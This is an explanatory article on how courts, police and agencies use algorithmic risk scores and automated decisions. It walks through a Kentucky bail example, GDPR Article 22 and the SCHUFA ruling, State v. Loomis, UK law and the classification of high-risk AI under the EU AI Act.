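# Decision-support and decision-making systems in law: telling them apart and governing each

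## What it means for a system to support or to make a legal decision

Courts, police forces, prisons and welfare agencies use software in many kinds of legal decisions, from holding a suspect before trial to stopping a benefit or fining a driver. The software may either support the decision or make it. A decision-support system produces output that informs a legal decision, such as a risk score that a judge reads before setting bail, but a person remains responsible for making the decision. A decision-making system, which lawyers often call an automated decision system, produces output that takes legal effect without a person deciding the individual case, as when a speed camera's reading automatically results in a fine.

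The same program can support a decision or make one, depending on how its output is used. A risk score supports a decision when a judge reads it and then rules. If a system automatically releases everyone who scores below a threshold, the same score becomes part of a decision-making system, even though the scoring code is unchanged. A vendor's description of the product therefore does little to settle which kind of system it is.

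Legal decisions also have a structure that most other decisions lack. A statute or court rule gives a particular judge or official the authority to settle the question. That authority usually includes discretion, which means the law leaves several outcomes open and the decision-maker must judge which one fits the case. The decision-maker commonly has to give reasons, setting out the facts and rules behind the result. The person affected gets a hearing to put their side, and can afterwards appeal to someone with the power to change the outcome. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, describes administrative law, the law governing public bodies, as having developed to hold human officials accountable and to supervise their discretion. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) treats making a decision and later reviewing it as two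 inseparable processes.

Discretion is hard to program. A programmer can encode a rule, but whoever turns a discretion into a rule has exercised it once, in advance, for everyone. The need for reasons is also a problem for software, because a person appealing an unexplained result has very little to challenge.

### One bail case in six stages

Kentucky's pretrial release procedure is easy to follow because a single statewide agency runs it. The agency has 275 staff covering 120 counties and 70 jails (Darcy, 2026, *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*). Suppose police there arrest a man for assault after a fight and book him into jail.

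The defendant's case begins with recorded facts. A pretrial specialist types the police citation into the agency's system and looks up his record in the state courts' database and the national crime database. He may refuse an interview, but staff must still run the background check and risk assessment, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page. Software is already involved at this stage, matching names to files. If it attaches another man's conviction to the defendant's file, the specialist can catch the mistake, and so can the defendant if someone shows him the file.

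The next step is prediction. A different employee applies the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment instrument that uses nine factors to estimate the chance of an event such as rearrest or failure to appear in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the tool's weights appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The paper writes the tool's prediction as $\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$, where $X$ stands for recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's own prediction is $\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. Here $U$ covers what a judge may notice and the records lack, such as remorse, which can improve the prediction. The term $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner, which can distort it. In Kentucky the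 specialist calls the judge to set the bond, so much of $U$ probably never reaches the judge.

To turn a predicted probability into a recommendation, someone must set a threshold, the score above which the system treats a case as positive. For example, they must decide whether a 20 per cent chance of rearrest counts as high risk, or whether the cut-off should be 35 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice, and they are right, because it trades the liberty of people who would not have reoffended against the safety of people whom others would have harmed. Someone made that choice long before the case arose, and a judge can question it only if they know it exists.

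The judge makes the decision. Within 24 hours of booking, the specialist must call the judge with the citation, the criminal history and a report containing the scores and the recommendation. The judge can release the man on his signature and a promise to appear, require cash, or choose something in between. Under the state's bail statute, as published by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the court "shall consider" the risk assessment along with other statutory factors. The judge must therefore weigh the score but may still depart from it. Departing from a system's recommendation is called an override. The call is also the last point at which a person with authority can stop a bad prediction before the man loses his liberty because of it.

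The next step is execution, in which the specialist enters the ruling and sends paperwork to the jail, and the jail sends back a confirmation. Errors happen here too, such as applying the right order to the wrong prisoner. But automating this step alone would not create a decision-making system, because the software would only carry out what a judge had decided. The last step is review, in which the man's lawyer can ask for different terms or go to a higher court. A successful challenge changes the order but cannot undo the time he has already spent in jail.

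If the charge is shoplifting instead, the defendant may be released without a call to a judge. Since January 2017, Kentucky's specialists have had to check whether defendants qualify for this under criteria set by the state's Supreme Court. The protocol covers low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours and certain minor felonies. A person still handles the file, but if the criteria leave that person nothing to weigh, a short script could produce the same results, and the court effectively made the decision when it set the criteria. The protocol can only release people, and anyone who fails its criteria goes to a judge.

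Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that any system that acts must keep prediction, recommendation, decision and execution apart, with separate controls on the output, the decision and the action. The shoplifting case gives a good reason to do so, because the risk tool is identical in both versions and only the stage after it changes.

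### Who decides, and by what method

People often confuse the question of who decides a case with the question of whether the system's output comes from written rules or from a prediction. A rule-based system applies conditions written in advance to recorded facts. A predictive system estimates an unknown or future fact about a person, place or case from patterns in past data.

In the RAND report *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) use the first question to sort tools into three levels: decision support only, human review required, and fully automated. The middle level is procedurally decision support because a person must approve each action, but that requirement doesn't establish how much the approver actually decides. In a footnote, they describe fully automated systems as rule-based and static. That may fit the systems they had in mind, but as a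 definition it assumes an answer to the second question while addressing the first. No technical barrier prevents an agency from letting a prediction trigger an action automatically.

The law firm Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that European regulators' draft guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats automated decisions and profiling as independent of each other. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A system can therefore make automated decisions, profile people, do both or do neither. The regulators gave speeding fines as an example of automated decisions without profiling.

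| | A person decides the case | No person decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules** | A sentencing calculator looks up the offence and the offender's record in an official table and returns a range; the judge passes sentence | A camera records a speed above the limit and the system issues a fine |
| **Prediction** | A risk score goes to the judge who sets bail | A fraud score passes a threshold and the system stops a benefit payment before any official opens the file |

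The method matters because rule-based and predictive systems make different kinds of error. A rule-based system goes wrong when its rule misstates the law or a recorded fact is false, and a lawyer can check both in a single case by reading the statute and testing the camera. A lawyer can't check a prediction this way. If a tool gives a man a 30 per cent chance of rearrest and police never arrest him again, the score may still have been sound. If the judge detains him because of the score, nobody will learn what he would have done if released. The evidence about a predictive system comes from large numbers of cases and is little help to one defendant. This is a large part of why the bottom right-hand box is the most contested of the four.

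### Where these systems came from

Prediction entered criminal justice as advice to people who already had wide discretion. In the early twentieth century, American states moved towards indeterminate sentences, which gave parole boards wide power over when prisoners went home (Harcourt 2003, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*). The boards needed a way to decide whom to release. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, in which he counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each man. Schuessler reprints a table covering 1,000 of the men. It shows that 1.5 per cent of those with 16 or more favourable factors violated parole, compared with 76 per cent of those with two to four. Criminologists call such methods actuarial because they work from group rates, as insurers do. The methods spread through criminal justice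 agencies mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*.

In those same two decades, computer scientists were building legal expert systems, which held the law as explicit "if A, then B" rules and reasoned from those rules rather than from data about past offenders. In the best-known example, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program, which they published in 1986. Much of the early hope was for tools that lawyers would consult, though some researchers wanted an automated judge. The difficulty was open-textured language, because a program can test whether a person was born after a given date far more easily than whether someone acted "reasonably".

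The risk tools now used in American courts developed from the parole tables and have changed less than the word "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most use older statistical methods. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Language models, the newest of these systems, enter the process at a different point because they can draft the text of a ruling. In *AI-Supported Adjudicators*, Beatson (2021) proposed that statutes authorise tools that supply tribunal members with relevant information. A draft ruling goes further because it contains the reasons, which an appeal court reads to learn how the judge thought. Deputat notes in a thesis on civil courts that many jurisdictions prohibit fully automated adjudication. A judge who signs a machine's draft complies with that prohibition, at least formally.

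### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents usually describe the human role with a phrase borrowed from engineering. Under the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), a human is "in the loop" when the system only provides recommendations or input and nothing happens until the person acts. A human "on the loop" monitors a system that runs by itself, and can take over when something goes wrong. The PDPC calls this role "over the loop", but DPEX Network's *'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand* separates the two terms and uses "over the loop" for governance of the system as a whole. The distinction is useful because monitoring cases is a different job from setting the policy for all of them.

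In the bail example, the judge on the telephone is in the loop. If software released people automatically while a supervisor watched a screen and could halt any release, the supervisor would be on the loop. The justices who wrote the criteria for release without a judge are over the loop because they shape thousands of outcomes without seeing any of the files.

All three phrases describe where a person sits in a procedure, but not how much that person affects the result. A judge who reads the report, rings back with questions and rejects the recommendation is in the loop, but so is a judge who agrees to whatever the specialist reads out. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, an article on partly automated government decisions, warns that officials who trust a computer too much, as the second judge trusts the specialist, can in effect give up their own discretion. This tendency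 to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* argues that lawmakers like human oversight because it is easy to require and observe, but that it can become an "empty procedural shell".

But judges also often override risk tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The same label therefore covers cases where the human adds nothing to the system's output and cases where the output has almost no effect on the decision. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of how people use the output, which a workflow diagram doesn't provide.

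### Who has to catch the error

The distinction matters for safety because it determines who must catch a mistake. In the earlier example, a man's file contains another person's conviction. If the system only supports the decision, the judge is the last safeguard, which is a fair burden only if the judge can see where the score came from, has a few minutes to check it, and is free to disagree. With a decision-making system, nobody reviews the man's case before the result takes effect. The error must be caught beforehand by the people who write the rules, test the software and clean the records, or afterwards by the man himself, who has to notice it from a cell and get someone to listen.

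Decision support is not always the safer choice. Officials make errors when they are tired, while a system that applies a correct rule to correct facts gives the same answer at any hour. Sales argues that digital government should be embraced. But a faulty rule causes the same error in every case it touches, so an agency that removes the official needs better testing and a faster way to correct errors than it did before.

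The most dangerous arrangement is one in which the people involved disagree about whether the system supports decisions or makes them. If the developer tests it lightly because a judge will check the result, and the judge checks lightly on the assumption that the developer has tested it, neither catches a wrongful conviction.

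## Deciding whether a decision counts as automated in law

When a developer and a judge each rely on the other to check a prediction, someone may later ask a court which of them made the decision. In the EU, the answer usually starts with Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. To determine whether the article covers a system, an official has to ask, in order, whether there is a decision about a person, whether it has such effects, and whether a human had any meaningful involvement in it.

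In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (reprinted with an introduction in Noguera (2024), *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains, although the wording reads like a right that people have to claim. Under its three exceptions, an organisation may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Public authorities rarely have contracts with the people they decide about, and consent means little when the authority can stop someone's benefit, so in practice an authority needs a statute to automate a serious decision.

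### Decision, effect and involvement

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment software that rejects people without human intervention. Sorting cases can also amount to deciding them. For example, software that divides benefit claims into two queues has refused the claims in the second queue if officials never open it, but has only set the order of work if officials examine both queues with equal care.

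Legal or similarly serious effects are usually easy to establish in law enforcement and public administration. Guidelines that European data protection regulators finalised in 2018 give denial of housing benefit and refusal of entry to a country as examples of legal effects. Being refused credit or a job can be similarly serious even though it doesn't change the person's legal status. It is harder to decide when police put someone on a list for extra attention. The listing alone may change nothing, but repeated visits to the person's home because of it could well be serious enough.

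The question about human involvement comes from the word "solely". Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, even though a literal reading of "solely" would exclude any decision an official had approved with one click. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

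A decision may be made before the case reaches a human reviewer. Officials are often tempted to start with the reviewer, who is easy to find on a workflow diagram, but this assumes that the decision is made at the review step.

### The separate rule for police and criminal courts

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process personal data to deal with crime. Its Article 11 requires each member state to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least the right to human intervention. The article has no exception for consent or contracts. It also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or health.

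The purpose of the processing determines which law applies, so one score can fall under both the GDPR and the Directive. The GDPR normally applies when a welfare agency uses a fraud score to stop a payment, while the Directive applies when a prosecutor uses the same score to decide on charges. Because a directive works through national legislation, the prosecutor has to check the national statute to determine whether the decision counts as automated.

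Both articles allow automated decisions in some cases. A parliament could authorise a police force to act on a prediction without an officer's involvement, if the statute included adequate safeguards and the measure respected fundamental rights. A force without such a statute cannot rely on suspects' consent instead.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96 per cent. It described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that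 it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

She complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. Both companies had a defence, since SCHUFA had only calculated the score and, as Noguera notes, a bank employee had made the final decision on the loan.

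The CJEU interpreted "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, and nobody disputed that it was profiling. On the effects, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Because the lender's action "draws strongly" on the score, which plays "a determining role" in granting credit, the CJEU found that the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

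This reasoning lets the CJEU treat the score as the decision, rather than the bank's later refusal. Nobody took part in the scoring, so the bank employee's work has no bearing on whether the decision was "solely" automated. If the refusal were the decision, somebody would have to judge how much the employee contributed to it. The employee's work still matters to the question of effects, because the finding that the score determined the outcome would have been weaker if the employee had often lent to people with low scores.

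The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to information about the logic behind it. Under that reading, SCHUFA would owe OQ no such information, and the bank could not supply it because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The judgment allowed SCHUFA's scoring only if one of the exceptions applied, and left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provided one. A national law that authorises automated decisions must require sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the result.

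### What remains of the human signature

Since the judgment, having a person at the final step is not enough by itself to keep a decision outside Article 22. According to Noguera, companies generally believed before then that it was. An agency cannot show that a person made a decision merely by producing a form with an official's name on it, because the decision may already have been made when the score arrived.

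But the CJEU did not examine what the bank employee had done or hold that the bank's own refusal was automated. The referring court made the finding about "almost all cases" and built it into its question. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, call that premise questionable. In their experience as lawyers, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts to consider other factors too. They conclude that a score falls outside Article 22 if it is only one of several factors and does not determine the decision. They also report that Hamburg's data protection regulator reads the judgment more broadly, as applying to AI-based decision systems in general.

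The narrower reading fits the judgment better because the CJEU's answer concerned a recipient that draws strongly on the score. The contracts are poor evidence, though, because lenders told to consider other factors may not do so, and the CJEU's test depends on what happens to applicants with low scores.

The test is hard to apply in advance. In the Verfassungsblog article, Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. Yet the scoring company has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and notes that American credit reporting law already requires agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used. A public agency that buys scores can reduce the problem by recording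 how often its staff depart from the scores and sharing the figures with the supplier.

### From credit to criminal justice

Genicot expects the judgment to matter wherever one body, public or private, uses a score that another has produced. Criminal justice has many such arrangements. Suppose a prison service calculates a risk score and sends it to a parole board, which refuses release to nearly every prisoner who scores above a threshold. The Directive uses the same phrase, "based solely on automated processing", so a prisoner's lawyer could argue that the prison service made the decision when it calculated the score.

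The argument has two weaknesses. First, the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR, and part of its reasoning depended on a right to information about the logic of a decision. The Directive's provision on access to data does not explicitly state that right, so calling the score a decision would do less to close a gap in protection. Second, many police forces run their own tools. When the same force produces the score and acts on it, no outside company is avoiding its duties, and a court can ask directly whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

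Judges also differ from bank employees in that they hear the defendant and usually have to give reasons. If a European tool influenced judges as little as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found American ones do, its score would not play a determining role and so would not count as a decision under SCHUFA.

The SCHUFA judgment therefore applies most readily to decisions that officials make in large numbers, on paper and without a hearing. Assigning prisoners to security levels is one example, and choosing which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud may be another. A contested bail hearing with a lawyer present is much further from the facts of SCHUFA, unless the judge follows the score nearly every time.

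### Reviewing matches between passengers and suspects

The CJEU had already ruled on human review in a security setting in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian human rights group's challenge to Belgium's law on airline passenger data. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the records with police databases and with criteria written in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or other serious crime.

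The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Staff must review every positive match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. This review is needed because the software is often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five of every six people it flagged were false positives. Without the review, the unit would have passed all of these matches to the police.

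The CJEU also requires member states to give the staff who review matches clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime. Staff must apply them consistently and without discrimination, and the unit must keep records so that others can verify that it acted lawfully. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's result. The CJEU ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention.

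This goes further than Article 22, which lets an organisation avoid the prohibition by involving a person or rely on an exception. The passenger directive requires individual review by a person in every case. That requirement comes from the directive's own text, so the ruling does not automatically extend to every police tool. Still, the judgment gives police forces more detail on how to review a machine's match properly than either the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive.

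### The UK's shift from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU, but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025, and its provisions on these decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation outside law enforcement may now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity.

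Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful, so the definition can change without a new Act.

The Act adds separate rules for police and other law enforcement bodies to the Data Protection Act 2018. These cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect, so an automatic decision to take no action against a suspect would not normally be covered. If the decision uses sensitive data, the body needs the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. The usual safeguards apply, but the body may withhold them for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation or national security.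 It must then have a person reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

That exemption can leave a suspect unaware that software made the decision, and the human check may come only after the harm. But telling a suspect about a live investigation could ruin it, and the Act does at least require a later human review.

An EU police force that wrongly describes an automated decision as human may have acted without any legal basis, while a British force that makes the same mistake may only have failed to provide the required safeguards. But data protection law does not itself give anyone the power to arrest or detain. Where another statute gives such a power to a constable with reasonable grounds for suspicion, the constable still has to hold that suspicion.

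### Loomis and the score that may not be determinative

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Defendants who object to a risk score usually rely on the constitutional right to due process, as Eric Loomis did in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge referred to his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, and that predictions based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

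In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge also may not treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether such tools classify minority offenders as higher risk too often. The chief justice stressed in a concurring opinion that judges may consider the tool but may not rely on it.

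Loomis and SCHUFA set almost the same test. The Wisconsin court permits a score that is not determinative, and the CJEU leaves a score outside Article 22 when it does not play a determining role. But the courts look at different evidence. The CJEU looks at what usually happens to people with a given score, while the Wisconsin court looks at the reasons the judge gave. Reasons are easier for an appeal court to check, but a judge can be swayed by a score and then find other grounds for the same sentence. Such a judge would satisfy Loomis, and only figures from many cases would reveal the pattern. Loomis also binds only Wisconsin's courts.

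### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its draft of Article 22 kept the existing grounds of contract, legal authorisation and consent, but presented them as conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the draft moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban.

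The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, scaled back the proposed changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The presidency's explanatory note of 17 April, published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that its revised text preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions. But the revised text kept a clarification in a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) that an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision. The June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to the article or the recital.

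The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Neither *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) nor *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) lists a change to Article 22 among its main points. The Council therefore most likely kept the prohibition and the looser reading of contractual necessity.

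Parliament seems to be heading the same way. A joint draft report from two of its committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament should settle its position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only then, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November. Until they finish, the present Article 22 remains in force.

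The outcome matters less for courts and police than the dispute suggests, because the clarification about contracts mainly helps banks, insurers and online businesses, and the package does not amend Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive.

### An officer who agrees 98 times out of 100

Suppose police software recommends either a night in custody or release for each person under arrest. Over a month, an officer reviews 100 recommendations, spends less than a minute on each, and confirms 98.

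Each case clearly involves a decision, but SCHUFA adds the possibility that it happens when the software makes its recommendation. The CJEU was concerned with unfavourable scores that led to refusals, so 98 per cent agreement overall does not by itself show that officers followed unfavourable recommendations in "almost all cases". Suppose the software recommended custody for ten people and release for another 90, and the officer disagreed twice, giving 98 per cent agreement. The officer would have followed only 80 per cent of the recommendations to detain if both disagreements concerned people recommended for custody, but all of them if both concerned people recommended for release.

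Even complete agreement would not prove that the software determined the result. Most of the 90 may be first-time shoplifters whom any officer would have released without the software's advice. A court would need to know roughly what officers decide without a recommendation.

The effects are easier to judge. A night in a cell is an adverse legal effect, so the ten custody cases matter most under the rules for police.

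The most damaging fact about the officer's involvement is that each case got only a minute, which is too little time to read a criminal record, listen to the suspect and consider whether bail conditions would work, though it is enough to confirm that a warrant names the right person. The two disagreements prove that the officer can reject a recommendation, but they reveal little about how carefully the officer considered the other 98 cases. Unless the force can show that the officer had studied the files beforehand, a court would probably find that the involvement was not meaningful. The consequences of that finding depend on the law that applies.

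| Rule | What the court would examine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| **Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11** | Whether the officer considered each custody case | Unlawful unless a statute authorises automated custody decisions and provides safeguards |
| **GDPR, Article 22**, if a benefits official worked this way | Whether the recommendation determines who loses a payment, and whether the official's review is a token | Prohibited unless a statute authorises it, since contract and consent are unlikely to apply |
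| **Passenger data directive**, if the officer were checking matches | Whether the officer checked each match against objective criteria | A breach if the officer skipped the check, even where the match was correct |
| **UK rules for police** | Whether involvement in the adverse decisions was meaningful | Data protection law may allow it with safeguards, but the officer must still meet the legal conditions for detention |
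| **Loomis**, if a Wisconsin judge sentenced people this way | Whether the judge gave independent reasons for each sentence | Lawful if the reasons are adequate, since neither speed nor agreement is a breach by itself |

With passenger data, such a high rate of agreement would be a warning. If five of every six matches are wrong, about 83 of every 100 people flagged are false positives. An officer who rejected only two of those 100 matches would send the names of at least 81 wrongly flagged people to the police.

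## Deciding whether a support tool is still high-risk under the EU AI Act

An AI system used by a court or police force can be high-risk under the EU AI Act even when a person stays firmly in charge of the decisions. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on a longer list of uses that could seriously harm people's safety or rights. Whether a tool is on that list depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not take a tool off the list, because the reviewer does not change what the tool is for. By contrast, meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside the prohibition on solely automated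 decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a tool can avoid that prohibition and still be high-risk under the Act.

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight to argue that its system is not high-risk. Most of the other duties that come with high-risk status also fall on the provider, usually the organisation that develops the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider must reduce the product's risks, document how it works, declare that it meets the rules and register it in an EU database. The deployer, usually the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties, such as telling people about the AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

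A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules merely by excluding the Act's listed high-risk uses in its terms of service. If its sales material promotes a general-purpose tool for one of those uses, the European Commission treats that use as part of the tool's intended purpose. A user can also change the purpose. If a court sets up an ordinary chatbot to draft rulings, and the chatbot's maker has clearly and consistently ruled out judicial work, the court becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

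The software must also be an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that only compares a recorded speed with the limit probably does not qualify, even if it fines drivers without any official taking part. The Act can therefore regulate a decision-support system but not a decision-making one. But it can also cover rule-based software. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, includes expert systems in a list of AI technologies that outside assessors may examine.

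### Tools for judges

Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, grouped into eight areas. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret the facts and the law, and to apply the law to the case before it. It also covers similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The European Commission reads research and application as alternatives, although the text joins them with "and", which could mean that a tool has to help with both. On the Commission's reading, a tool that helps with either is covered, even if it doesn't recommend a result.

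Courts and tribunals are judicial authorities, but data protection and competition authorities are not, even though they issue binding decisions. A court-appointed psychologist may be acting on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by one party is not, and neither are the parties' lawyers. A judge and a claimant's lawyer could therefore use similar software to find precedents, and only the version intended for the judge would be high-risk. Tools that benefits agencies use to decide who qualifies for essential public assistance fall under point 5 instead.

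According to Recital 61, lawmakers classed judges' tools as high-risk because they were concerned about bias, error and opacity. AI may support judges under the recital, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides interpretation and does not create a duty by itself, so this sentence is weaker than a ban on automated judgments. The recital also excludes software for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from published rulings, from the high-risk category.

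### Tools for police, prosecutors and prisons

Point 6 lists five uses in law enforcement:

- assessing the risk that a person will become a victim of crime
- lie detection
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, as far as the Act's ban on certain crime predictions allows
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

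Probation, parole and prison services count as law enforcement under the Act, and criminal courts count as both law enforcement and judicial authorities. A reoffending score for a parole board or a sentencing judge would normally be covered.

A tool can be high-risk even if its purpose is to protect people. For example, police use some tools to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. The European Commission treats these as high-risk partly because officers who rely on a mistakenly low score may withhold protection.

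Point 6 does not cover tools that assess places without evaluating individuals. The Commission's example is software that rates the terrorism threat in a district of government buildings. Systems used for customs checks on goods are also outside point 6, unless the authority uses them to detect crimes in one of the five listed ways.

The distinction between tools that handle evidence is harder to defend. Software that checks whether a video is a deepfake is high-risk because it evaluates reliability. The Commission treats matching the marks on a bullet to a database of weapons as a records search, so software that does this is not high-risk, even though a wrong match could harm a defendant at least as much as a wrong finding about a video.

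### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed tool from high-risk classification if it meets any one of four conditions. These conditions are meant to identify tools that do not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission interprets them narrowly and does not let providers argue separately that a particular tool is unlikely to do harm.

The first exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, such as converting scanned papers into text, filing them under fixed headings and detecting duplicates. A tool that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because an official may never open the ones labeled "less useful". Tools that score or rank documents do not qualify for the same reason.

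A tool may also improve the result of work that a person has already completed. The clearest example is proofreading a finished ruling. The Commission would extend this to software that compares a judge's draft with the file and points out factual questions the draft doesn't address, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. Software that proposes a substantially different result no longer counts as improving the judge's work.

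The third exemption covers tools that look for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from those patterns. An agency might check completed benefit assessments this way and find that one office refuses far more claims than the others. The agency may reopen an assessment because of such a finding, but a person must first review the case properly, looking at the original evidence as well as the discrepancy. The tool may not work out criteria from old decisions and apply them to a live case.

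Preparatory tasks, which include indexing, searching and translating, come before the assessment itself. The Commission distinguishes general information from an evaluation of the case. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legislation and internal guidance is preparatory, unless it also shows how the legislation applies to the particular claimant.

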